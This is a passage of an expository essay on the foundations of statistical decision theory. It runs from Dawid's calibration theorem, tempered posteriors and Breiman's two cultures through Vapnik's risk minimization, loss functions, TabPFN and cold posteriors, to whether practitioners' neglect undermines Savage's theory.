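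The proof uses the errors, *Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ. Whatever has happened so far, the forecaster expects the next error to be zero on average. If the error on each selected day is divided by the number of days selected up to then, the running total of the results is a martingale. Its variance is at most a quarter of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/24, so the total converges to a finite value. This can happen only if the average error shrinks to zero.

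Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures turn out higher. By his own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was below one in a billion. He must still give a 50 per cent chance that tomorrow's temperature will exceed the median he states for it. He may have raised that median because of the warm weather, but once he has used all his information, he cannot coherently correct it further for his poor record.

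Dawid found this disturbing. No realistic forecaster is certain of being well calibrated, yet coherence requires it. He wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence was "shaken". He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors replace when it keeps making mistakes. He saw that revising probabilities in this way was incoherent and close to Box's proposal, and he admitted that it was not guaranteed to produce better forecasts.

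He left open whether some coherent set of probabilities might be well calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. If it rains whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 50 per cent, and never otherwise, then at least one of these two groups of days goes on for ever, and the forecasts for that group are badly calibrated.

Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem. Like de Finetti, he agreed that coherent opinions can be absurd. No finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite future. People also cannot state in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery, so real forecasters can only approximate the probabilities in the theorem. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, add that a forecaster who does not learn the results along the way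 need not always expect to be well calibrated.

Kadane's defence is correct, but it does not help the forecaster with 80 misses on the same side. If he decides that he stated his probabilities badly and starts again, he is doing what Dawid recommended.

### Wrong models and tempered posteriors

Bayesians have often hoped that a wrong model will at least lead them to the best approximation it contains. With *n* independent observations, the posterior is roughly proportional to

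π(*θ*) · exp(−*n* · [*d*(*θ*) − *d*\*]).

Here *d*(*θ*) is the average difference between the logarithm of an observation's true probability and the logarithm of the probability that *θ* gives it, and *d*\* is the smallest value of *d*(*θ*) in the model. The posterior should therefore concentrate where *d*(*θ*) is smallest. For the fair coin, *d*(*θ*) is the same at 20 and 80 per cent, so which of the two the posterior favours depends on chance.

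Grünwald and van Ommen found that this hope can fail in ordinary regression. They simulated data with 50 candidate variables, only four of which affected the outcome. About half of the observations followed a linear model with random noise, and in the other half every variable and the outcome were zero. These zeros lie exactly on the correct line, but they violate the usual assumption that the noise has the same variance for every observation.

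The standard Bayesian analysis gave most of its posterior probability to models with many useless variables. Until it had 100 observations, its squared prediction error, averaged over 30 simulations, was about three times the best achievable. It took much longer to recover with 100 candidate variables. When the data met the assumptions, it did very well with either number of candidate variables. Standard frequentist methods of choosing variables also had severe problems with the data containing zeros.

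Bayes's theorem gives more weight to models for assigning high probability to the data, not for having a small squared error. In these simulations, many bad models averaged together gave very high probability to outcomes near zero, where half of the data lay, although their predictions elsewhere were poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", so it shows that this can happen but not how often. In the published version of the paper (2017), they mention later work on several real data sets in which their remedy did substantially better than the standard analysis.

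The remedy is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior is proportional to

Pr(*x* | *θ*)^*η* · π(*θ*), where *η* is between 0 and 1.

Setting *η* to 1 gives Bayes's theorem, and setting it to 0 means the data have no effect. Grünwald's SafeBayes method tries a range of values and, for each one, predicts every observation from the earlier ones. It scores the models in the posterior one at a time and averages their scores, so models that predict badly on their own worsen the score even if their mixture predicts well. In a similar example with 100 observations, it chose an *η* of about 0.4, so the data counted as about 40 observations.

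The junctions show what tempering can and cannot repair.

| Model | Standard deviation for the average rate | Junctions expected to have no accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.25 | about 3 |
| Poisson, tempered with *η* = 1/3 | 0.43 | about 3 |
| Negative binomial | 0.42 | about 10 |

Tempering corrects the engineer's overconfidence about the average, but she would still be badly wrong about how many junctions are safe. She needs the predictive check to discover that.

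A person who tempers her posterior no longer keeps to the conditional betting prices that de Finetti's theory requires. Grünwald and van Ommen show that, if *η* is small enough, a tempered posterior is also the ordinary posterior for a different model that contains the true distribution. But nobody could hold that model as a prior opinion, because writing it down requires knowing the true distribution. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing *η* don't work, because they favour values near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen say in their *Supplementary material* that tempering cannot solve every problem of this kind.

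Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, were more pessimistic. They showed that for any parametric Bayesian model and any amount of data, another model, as close to the first as one likes by standard measures of distance, leads to the opposite conclusion. This is a worst-case result and does not show that a statistician is likely to choose such a model. But it does mean that being close to the truth by these measures does not guarantee a good answer.

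### Bayesian workflow

In 2010 Gelman and Shalizi still described their approach as a minority view. They had met Bayesians who refused to check their models because they considered the models subjective by definition. Checking has since become much easier. Packages for Stan and Python plot simulated data sets next to the real one with a single command.

In 2020 Gelman, Aki Vehtari and their colleagues set out a broader routine called "Bayesian workflow". Before fitting a model, researchers simulate data from the prior to see whether it implies absurd results. They also simulate data from known parameter values and check that the software recovers them, since a computing error can produce a bad posterior. After fitting the model to the real data, they run predictive checks, expand the model where it fails, and compare the results from successive versions.

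Lindley warned that choosing a model after looking at the data can lead to "spurious precision", and the routine makes this worry more pressing. An engineer who tries six models and keeps the last one calculates her posterior as if she had meant to use that model all along, so the posterior leaves out her uncertainty about the choice. She can reduce the problem by fitting one larger model that includes the others as special cases, or by reporting how much the answer changed from one model to the next. She can test the final model more strictly by checking how well it predicts next year's accidents, which she did not use to choose it.

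## Machine learning's use of loss functions without the axioms

The American statistician Leo Breiman thought predicting new data was the main test of a statistical method. He gave up a university post in probability and spent thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles. When he joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980, he found that every article in the leading theoretical journal began by assuming a model for the data.

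Almost all researchers in machine learning, who write programs that learn to predict from examples, adopted Breiman's test. They also minimize average losses, as Wald did, but few start from his principles or Savage's.

### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume that the data came from a process of a particular form, such as a straight line plus random noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians were data modellers.

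His main complaint was that their conclusions describe the model and may not describe nature. The usual checks of fit are poor at detecting a wrong model when there are many variables. In a simulation with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Many different models can also fit about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30 for a regression, and the few that fit best may lead to completely different conclusions about which variables matter.

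Breiman preferred to set some of the data aside, fit the model to the rest, and count its mistakes on the held-out part. His favourite method by this measure was the random forest. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest is a hundred or so trees, each grown from a random resample of the data with a random choice of variables at each question, and its prediction is the majority answer.

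| Data set | Errors, single tree | Errors, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

He also compared the forest with a conventional data model, using records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient would survive gives an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4 per cent, and the forest 12.3 per cent. When Breiman used only the two variables that looked most important in the logistic regression, the error rate was 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Either of the forest's two highest-ranked variables gave 14.3 per cent by itself. The forest's advantage over logistic regression was only about eight patients, but the example shows that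 a model can appear to identify important causes while predicting almost nothing.

### Replies from Cox and Efron

Bradic and Zhu (2021) recall in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"* that statisticians received the paper with "plenty of disbelief". In a reply published with Breiman's paper, David Cox accepted that an algorithm might be best when future cases resemble the data, as in flood forecasting. But people often want predictions for changed conditions, such as how many cancers a country would avoid if its doctors used 10 per cent fewer X-rays. Cox thought, and Breiman agreed, that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

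Bradley Efron wrote that Breiman's paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He said that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. A post office needs only a method that reads addresses correctly, but a medical researcher also wants to know what causes the disease. Breiman answered that the more accurately a model predicts, the more we can trust it to identify the variables that matter.

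Efron (2020) returned to the dispute in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* and admitted that Breiman had been "more prescient than me". But he also tested Breiman's answer, using the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, half of them with prostate cancer. A random forest trained on 51 of the men misclassified only one of the other 51. Efron then removed all 348 genes that the forest had used and trained a new one, which made no mistakes. So accurate prediction did not show which genes were important, because many different sets of genes weakly related to the disease predicted it equally well.

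For the twentieth anniversary of Breiman's paper, Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, argued that the verdict "Breiman won" was too simple. Statisticians had adopted his algorithms, but they had also worked out when a random forest's predictions are approximately normal, which lets them attach a margin of error. Hooker and Mentch also advised against Breiman's way of measuring a variable's importance, which is to shuffle its values among the cases and see how much worse the predictions become. If someone shuffles heights among patients of all ages, the forest has to make predictions for toddlers listed as two metres tall, and its errors on them are weak evidence about real patients.

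Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, still rejected Breiman's analysis because it ranked prediction above explanation. Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, were more interested in models that combine parts of both kinds, but found that choosing the combination remains difficult. None of these disagreements is about coherence. Both cultures did most of their work without priors, and Breiman said he was somewhat disinclined to use a Bayesian model.

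### Empirical risk minimization

The most direct link between machine learning and Wald is the theory of the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik supposes that each case has inputs *x* and an outcome *y*, drawn from an unknown distribution P. A program has to choose a function *f* from some set, such as all straight lines or all the functions that a certain neural network can compute. The risk of a function is its expected loss on a new case,

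R(*f*) = E[L(*y*, *f*(*x*))].

Nobody can calculate this without knowing P. Empirical risk minimization therefore means choosing the function with the smallest average loss on the *n* cases in the training data,

(1/*n*) · Σ L(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*)).

Vapnik and Wald both use the word "risk", but they average over different things.

| Quantity | What it describes | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
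| Empirical risk | One function | The cases in the training data |
| Vapnik's risk | One function | New cases from P |
| Wald's risk | The whole procedure for choosing a function | New cases from P, and all the training data that P might have produced |

In Wald's terms, the state of the world is P, the action is the choice of a function, the loss is that function's risk in Vapnik's sense, and a learning algorithm is a decision rule.

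A low empirical risk can be misleading. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a program memorizes the records of 1,000 patients and predicts that everyone else is healthy. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but it misses every new patient who is ill.

Vapnik dealt with this by measuring how flexible a set of functions is. Its VC dimension, *h*, is the largest number of cases that the functions can split into two classes in every possible way. For straight-line rules with ten inputs, *h* is 11. He proved that, with probability at least 1 − *η*, the error rate on new cases exceeds the training error rate by no more than

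√{[*h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) − ln *η*]/*n*},

whichever function the program chooses. With ten inputs, 10,000 cases and *η* = 0.05, the limit is 9.8 percentage points. It holds for every distribution P, so it is a worst-case guarantee in the spirit of Wald's minimax rule, and it needs no prior.

### What each loss function elicits

The choice of loss determines what a program learns to predict. Suppose five deliveries from a shop took 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 days, and a program has to predict how long the next one will take.

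With squared error, the expected loss of predicting *a* is

E[(*y* − *a*)²] = Var(*y*) + (E[*y*] − *a*)²,

which is smallest when *a* is the mean. With absolute error, raising *a* slightly increases the loss for every delivery quicker than *a* and reduces it by the same amount for every slower one. The loss stops falling when the two groups are equally large, so the best prediction is the median. If any wrong answer costs 1 and the right one costs nothing, the best prediction is the most common value. Vapnik (1999), in *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, uses this last loss for classification and squared error for regression.

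The program can also state probabilities. Log loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the program gave to what actually happened. If an event has probability *p* and the program announces *q*, the expected loss is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. Log loss therefore rewards honest probabilities, as de Finetti's quadratic rule does.

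| Loss | Best prediction | For the deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 4 days |
| Absolute error | Median | 2 days |
| Right or wrong | Most common value | 1 day |
| Log loss | The probability of each outcome | 40% for 1 day, 20% each for 2, 4 and 12 |

A customer who asks when to expect the parcel could get any of the first three answers from the same data. Programmers often choose squared error because it is their software's default, and in doing so they decide that the customer wants the mean.

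### Likelihoods and priors under other names

Some of these losses are older statistical ideas in a new form. If a model gives probabilities *q*₁, …, *qₙ* to the outcomes that occurred, and the cases are independent, its total log loss is

−log *q*₁ − … − log *qₙ* = −log(*q*₁ · … · *qₙ*).

The product in brackets is the likelihood, so minimizing log loss is Fisher's method of maximum likelihood. Companies train language models with the same loss, applied to predictions of the next word or part of a word.

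Programmers also add a penalty for large parameters, often called weight decay. They minimize

Σ(*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*))² + *λ* · Σ*wⱼ*²,

where the *wⱼ* are the parameters (in a neural network, the weights) and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Now suppose that a Bayesian believes the outcomes have normal noise with variance *σ*² and gives each parameter an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance *τ*². The negative logarithm of her posterior is, apart from a constant,

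Σ(*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*))²/(2*σ*²) + Σ*wⱼ*²/(2*τ*²).

Multiplying this by 2*σ*² gives the programmer's formula, with *λ* = *σ*²/*τ*². The penalized estimate is therefore the peak of her posterior.

The programmer need not share her beliefs. Vapnik derived the same penalty by limiting the size of the weights in order to restrict the network's flexibility. People usually try several values of *λ* and keep the one that predicts best on data they set aside. If that value is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, they act as if they had a prior with a standard deviation of 0.32. But they chose *λ* after looking at the data and would change it if another value predicted better.

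Using the peak also departs from Savage's theory, under which people should average over the whole posterior. The peak also depends on the scale. If the inspector has a flat prior and finds 4 defective items in 20, his posterior peaks at 20 per cent, but if he expresses the same posterior in terms of the logarithm of the odds, the peak moves to the equivalent of 22.7 per cent.

### The cost of a missed disease

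Wald left the choice of loss to the user, but machine learning researchers usually choose a loss before they know who will use the program. This matters most when they judge the program by accuracy, the proportion of cases it gets right.

Suppose that missing a disease costs nine times as much as treating a healthy person. If a patient has probability *p* of being ill, the expected cost of not treating is 9*p* and the expected cost of treating is 1 − *p*. A doctor should therefore treat whenever

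9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.1.

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, which would put the threshold at 0.5. The difference is large in a clinic where 700 patients have a 2 per cent chance of being ill, 250 have a 20 per cent chance and 50 have a 70 per cent chance.

| Rule | Expected missed cases | Expected false alarms | Accuracy | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
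| Treat nobody | 99 | 0 | 90.1% | 891 |
| Treat above 50% | 64 | 15 | 92.1% | 591 |
| Treat above 10% | 14 | 215 | 77.1% | 341 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 901 | 9.9% | 901 |

The most accurate rule costs the clinic much more than the rule with a threshold of 10 per cent. A researcher who ranked the rules by accuracy would even place treating nobody above the rule that costs least. Breiman's error rates for hepatitis have the same weakness, because they count a wrongly predicted death and a wrongly predicted survival equally. He knew that the kind of error could matter, since he called his ozone project a failure for giving too many false alarms.

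A program trained with log loss largely avoids this problem because it gives the doctor a probability, and she can apply her own threshold, as the dealers in Andrews and Shapiro's model could if they knew the number of defective items. Researchers can therefore reasonably ignore how serious each kind of error is while training the program, provided its probabilities are accurate and someone takes the seriousness of errors into account before using it.

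### Why held-out tests seemed to be enough

Testing a program on held-out data hardly requires a theory of how the program works. Each prediction is right or wrong, so the number of mistakes is like the number of defective items in a sample. If a program makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 new cases, its true error rate is 20 per cent, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The same calculation applies whether the program uses Bayes's theorem, a random forest or a rule that nobody can explain. The resulting estimate is also much more precise than Vapnik's guarantee for straight-line rules with ten times as many cases.

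The test also takes little time. A company can check thousands of versions of a spam filter in the time it takes to run one drug trial, and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes. If a method is incoherent in a way that harms its predictions, the company will see the harm even if it doesn't know the cause. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) quotes the economist Matt Taddy, who wrote that such tests had "freed the ML engineer from the need to theorize about model quality".

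Small departures from the best possible estimate also matter less in prediction than in estimation. Efron considers 25 measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1. The sample median has a 57 per cent larger expected squared error than the sample average as an estimate of the distribution's mean, but only a 2 per cent larger one as a prediction of the next measurement, because most of the prediction error comes from the new measurement's own variation. Choosing an admissible estimator over an inadmissible one may therefore make very little difference in a prediction contest.

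The tests have limits, however. If 100 methods, each with a true error rate of 20 per cent, are tested on the same 1,000 cases and make their mistakes independently, the one with the fewest mistakes will appear to have an error rate of about 17 per cent. The test cases must also resemble those the program will be used on later, and choosing them at random from the existing data doesn't ensure this. In the prostate study, the forest had an error rate of 2 per cent on men chosen at random. The rate rose to 24 per cent when Efron trained the forest on the men with lower identification numbers and tested it on those with higher ones, probably because the laboratory's methods had changed slightly as the study went on.

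Dominitz and Manski want researchers to return to Wald for this reason. They would judge an algorithm by its average loss across the training samples it might have received, computed for each population that might have produced the data and each population in which people might use the algorithm. They would choose the algorithm with the smallest maximum regret. Efron wrote that no theory of optimal prediction existed yet, and they reply that Wald supplied one.

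Dominitz and Manski are right that a held-out test covers only one training sample and usually only one population. But their proposal requires a list of possible populations and restrictions on how outcomes for different kinds of people are related. Thirty yes-or-no questions about a patient have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, so even a million records provide no direct evidence about most of them. Dominitz and Manski admit that there is no general way to find the best rule and applications have to proceed case by case. For photographs or text, nobody knows how to write down a credible list of populations.

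Researchers compare algorithms by their average score over a collection of data sets. This amounts to a Bayes risk under a prior that gives each data set equal weight, but they choose the collection for convenience and do not claim that it represents their beliefs about future problems. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word*, stresses how much the ranking of procedures depends on the rule for evaluating predictions.

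### Expected utility in search and in reinforcement learning

Some parts of machine learning do use decision theory openly. Bayesian optimization is a way to search for good settings when each trial is expensive, as when a company has to train a large program to test one setting. The method keeps a probability distribution over the results of settings nobody has tried, and updates it by Bayes's theorem after each trial. A common rule is to try next the setting *s* with the largest expected improvement,

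E[max(*g*(*s*) − *g*\*, 0)],

where *g*(*s*) is the result of that setting and *g*\* is the best result so far.

Suppose that the best accuracy so far is 80 per cent. The distribution for setting A's accuracy is normal with a mean of 81 and a standard deviation of 1, and the one for setting B is normal with a mean of 79 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected improvement is 1.1 percentage points for A and 1.5 for B, so the rule is to try B. B will probably do worse than the best setting so far, but it has a better chance than A of a large gain.

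This method does calculate expected utility with a prior. But the prior is usually a standard one whose scale comes from the data, and most versions look only one trial ahead, whereas Savage's theory requires a plan for the whole search.

Reinforcement learning has an even more explicit goal. A program chooses actions, receives numerical rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, …, and has to find the policy that maximizes

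E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …],

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A program that learns to play Go might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it tries to maximize its chance of winning.

Savage derived utilities from preferences, but in reinforcement learning the programmer writes down the rewards. Most programs learn from the average results of many trials without keeping a prior over how the world works. They use the formula for expected utility because someone chose it as the goal. Its use is good evidence that the formula is practical for this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that anyone was persuaded by the axioms.

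### Networks trained on simulated data

The strongest case for Bayesian methods in recent machine learning is TabPFN, a series of neural networks that make predictions from tables, such as patients' records or loan applications. Its designers train the network on simulated tables, which they produce as follows:

1. Draw a process at random from a prior over the ways in which data might arise.
2. Use that process to simulate a table of inputs and outcomes.
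3. Hide some of the outcomes, and give the rest of the table to the network.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its log loss on the hidden outcomes.
5. Repeat this with millions of new tables.

A coin shows why the resulting predictions are approximately Bayesian. Suppose the designers draw a chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, simulate 11 tosses, and show the network the first 10. Among all the simulations with 7 heads in the first 10 tosses, the eleventh is heads two-thirds of the time. Since log loss elicits probabilities, the network with the lowest loss will predict heads with probability 2/3. This is the 8/12 that de Finetti's theory gives for a uniform prior, although the network never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. In general, the ideal prediction is

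∫ Pr(*y* | *x*, *θ*) · π(*θ* | D) d*θ*,

where D is the visible part of the table. Someone with a new table gives it to the trained network and receives predictions without any further training.

Until recently the best methods for tables were gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that networks of this new type have overtaken boosted trees on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks within the past year. The second version of TabPFN, for tables of up to 10,000 rows, did so first, followed by *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and TabPFN-3.

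Other researchers have found similar results. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored an average of 0.854 over 49 classification problems, compared with 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 predicted who would default on a loan better than CatBoost, the strongest conventional method tested, in 13 of 14 data sets. It also predicted how much the lender would lose better than CatBoost in 6 of 7.

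It does not win everywhere. The medical tests in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) include two databases of intensive-care patients.

| Medical data set | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The differences for diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between runs, but XGBoost's lead in intensive care is clear. In Wald's terms, neither method dominates the other.

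TabPFN shows that a good prior and an approximation to Bayes's theorem can beat methods that use neither. Like de Finetti's work, it emphasizes predicting observations instead of estimating parameters. But the prior is a computer program that generates varied tables, and TabPFN's designers refined the training to improve performance on benchmarks. A bank that uses TabPFN to predict defaults does not state its own opinion about borrowers. Its reason to trust the predictions is their accuracy on held-out loans, as it would be with a random forest.

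### Cold posteriors

Researchers have had more trouble applying Bayes's theorem directly to a network's weights. An ordinary neural network has a single value for each weight after training, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over all the weights and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from it. Averaging should protect against overconfidence, because networks that fit the data equally well can make different predictions about new cases.

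Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled such posteriors carefully by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The resulting predictions were systematically worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. They improved when Wenzel and colleagues replaced the posterior with a sharper distribution, proportional to

[Pr(D | *w*) · π(*w*)]^(1/*T*),

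where *w* stands for the weights and *T*, the temperature, is less than 1. With *T* = 1 this is Bayes's theorem. As *T* approaches zero, all the probability moves to the peak, where weight decay also leads. For example, an inspector with a flat prior who finds 4 defective items in 20 has a posterior with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. At *T* = 0.1 he would reason as if he had found 40 in 200, and it would shrink to 2.8.

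This is the opposite of Grünwald's remedy, which gives the data less weight than Bayes's theorem does. The result was embarrassing for Bayesians, since the exact posterior should give the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood are right. Wenzel and colleagues asked what use more accurate approximations were if the true posterior predicted poorly. They also noted that no company had publicly reported using a Bayesian neural network in practice.

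Researchers soon looked for faults in the priors and likelihoods. Programmers often train networks on altered copies of each photograph, such as mirror images, and the usual likelihood does not describe data produced this way. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that this practice largely caused the cold posterior effect, and that without it cold posteriors were unnecessary and could do harm.

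How people select the photographs may also matter. Suppose a data set includes a photograph only if three people independently give it the same label. If each would choose that label with probability *q*, the probability that all three do is *q*³, so the label is stronger evidence than one person's opinion. A likelihood that counts the label once gives it too little weight, and a cold posterior partly corrects this. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) points out that such selection can explain only part of the effect.

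*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with data augmentation alone, and with the prior alone. The normal prior on the weights is an obvious possible cause, because nobody has an opinion about the value of one weight among millions, and priors that allow more extreme weights reduce the effect. Even so, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that nobody had yet fully explained the effect.

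*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives the most useful account so far. A wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only when the posterior underfits, giving too much probability to networks that match even the training data poorly. Lowering the temperature *T* then moves probability towards networks that match the data better. The thesis also proves that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood, which depend on *T*.

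This answers the suggestion that Bayes's theorem had failed, since the fault lay in the assumptions people gave it. But a programmer who tries several temperatures and keeps the best has still chosen her prior and likelihood by their results. The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where the program has to act on its uncertainty. In *Priors Matter* (2025), a Bayesian program that learned to play simplified Atari games scored higher at lower temperatures, even though cooling made it understate its uncertainty. The experiment used 50 runs at each of five settings.

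## Whether neglect by practitioners counts against a normative theory

Few statisticians, drug regulators or machine learning researchers state both a personal prior and a utility, as Savage's theory requires. But the theory is about how people ought to choose, and people often choose otherwise. Their neglect might therefore be evidence of a flaw in the theory or only of their own failure to follow it.

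### Arithmetic, maps and mistakes

Savage did not think violations of his postulates were a reason to revise them, just as we wouldn't revise arithmetic because half a class got a sum wrong. Giocoli quotes him as using the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency", and when Allais caught him breaking one, he changed his choice.

Lindley makes the same point by comparing Savage with Euclid. A surveyor who measures the angles of a triangle and gets a total of 181 degrees blames his instruments, not geometry. Likewise, someone whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 105 per cent has measured her own opinions badly.

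Lindley also showed that applying the laws of probability can reduce such errors. Suppose a manager wants to estimate the probability that a new product will succeed. She can guess it directly, or judge it separately for each of four equally probable states of the economy and average the answers. If the product's chances are about the same in all four states, and her judgments are equally precise with unrelated errors, the average has about half the typical error of the direct guess.

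The comparison with arithmetic assumes that people who see their mistake will want to correct it. Pupils do when they see the right sum, but people in experiments on the axioms of rational choice often do not. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), participants could let rules such as transitivity make choices for them. They accepted about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for reversed versions of the same rules. They then chose between lotteries and saw where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of these cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and changed neither in just over a third.

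Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the standard ones look good. They left them out and used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

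Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. Anyone who prefers more money should therefore take the first. But in the last column, a person who did so wins nothing and knows that the other lottery would have paid €30. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70 per cent were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and ended up not endorsing the rule. (Dominance, the rule in this example, was the one rule for which intentional violations did not clearly outnumber mistakes.)

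Lindley's answer to cases like this was that winning nothing and regretting it is a worse consequence than just winning nothing, so a full description of the consequences removes the violation. This protects the postulates, but the postulates rule out very little if any feeling about a choice can count as one of its consequences. The two experiments show that one cannot simply assume that violations are mistakes. However, neither studied statisticians, and both used known probabilities, so they do not test whether people should have priors.

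### Considered judgment and informed refusal

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that even principles of deduction are justified by "their conformity with accepted deductive practice" (quoted in *Virtuously Circular*). We drop a rule if it leads to inferences we cannot accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. Philosophers call the result of this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium.

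According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view of this method admits only considered judgments, which people make when they are in a position to judge well. A biologist who habitually runs the test her software offers has not judged Savage's theory at all. *How to not do decision theory backwards* objects to the method itself, on the grounds that an intuition about one case does not directly justify a general principle and that people's intuitions differ. An expert's refusal to use a theory can still be useful evidence if it comes with a reason others can examine.

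Lindley used to challenge his critics to name the axiom they rejected. In *The Foundations of Statistics: Are There Any?*, the American decision theorist Jack Kiefer (1977) objected to the postulate that a person can rank every pair of acts. A statistician only has to pick one procedure from those available, which is a much weaker requirement. Kiefer also complained that the axioms allow any prior. He once asked a leading Bayesian for a prior for the distance to a newly discovered kind of object, such as the first pulsar. The Bayesian suggested some bets that Kiefer would surely refuse, then said that the prior would hardly matter with enough data. Kiefer replied that astronomers in this position have very few data.

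Kiefer had a more technical worry about relying on a single prior. Suppose an analyst's prior for some quantity is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and she has one measurement whose error also has standard deviation 1. With squared-error loss, her Bayes estimate is half the measurement. If the true value is 10, its risk is about 25. A second rule gives the same estimate, except that the estimate is never more than 1.5 from the measurement. Under her prior, this rule's expected loss is only 0.8 per cent higher, and its risk never exceeds 3.25, whatever the true value. Most of the practising Bayesians Kiefer questioned had never made such a comparison, and many quickly agreed that a rule like the second was more sensible.

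Savage could reply that an analyst who prefers the second rule does not really believe her normal prior, since a prior that allows more extreme values leads to estimates similar to that rule's. He would probably be right, but she learned this about her prior by comparing risks, which are averages over data she might have seen. Savage's theory gives her no reason to compare risks once she has her data.

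Shafer reached a milder conclusion than Kiefer. He argued that people construct their probabilities and preferences while they think about a problem, so an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares their problem to a gambler's in a game of chance. The analogy is good for an inspector with a long record of similar batches, but poor for an astronomer studying the first known pulsar.

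Lindley accepted Shafer's point that judgments made within a small world can look incoherent in a larger one. His remedy was to enlarge the small world, as with statistical models. Savage was more cautious and, according to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. If the theory applies only within small worlds, a scientist who ignores it in open-ended research may not be violating it.

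### Rules for people with limited time

A theory can also be right for someone who thinks instantly and effortlessly but a bad guide for everyone else. This is why I. J. Good advised taking into account the time and effort that thinking requires, which he called "Type II rationality".

Suppose an inspector, following a manual, rejects a batch when he finds 4 defective items. If six batches in seven are good, his expected cost is £145 a batch, while the best rule, rejecting at 5, would cost £105. If establishing the factory's record and working out the losses takes £2,000 of staff time, the analysis recovers its cost after 50 batches, so an inspector with only ten batches should keep using the manual.

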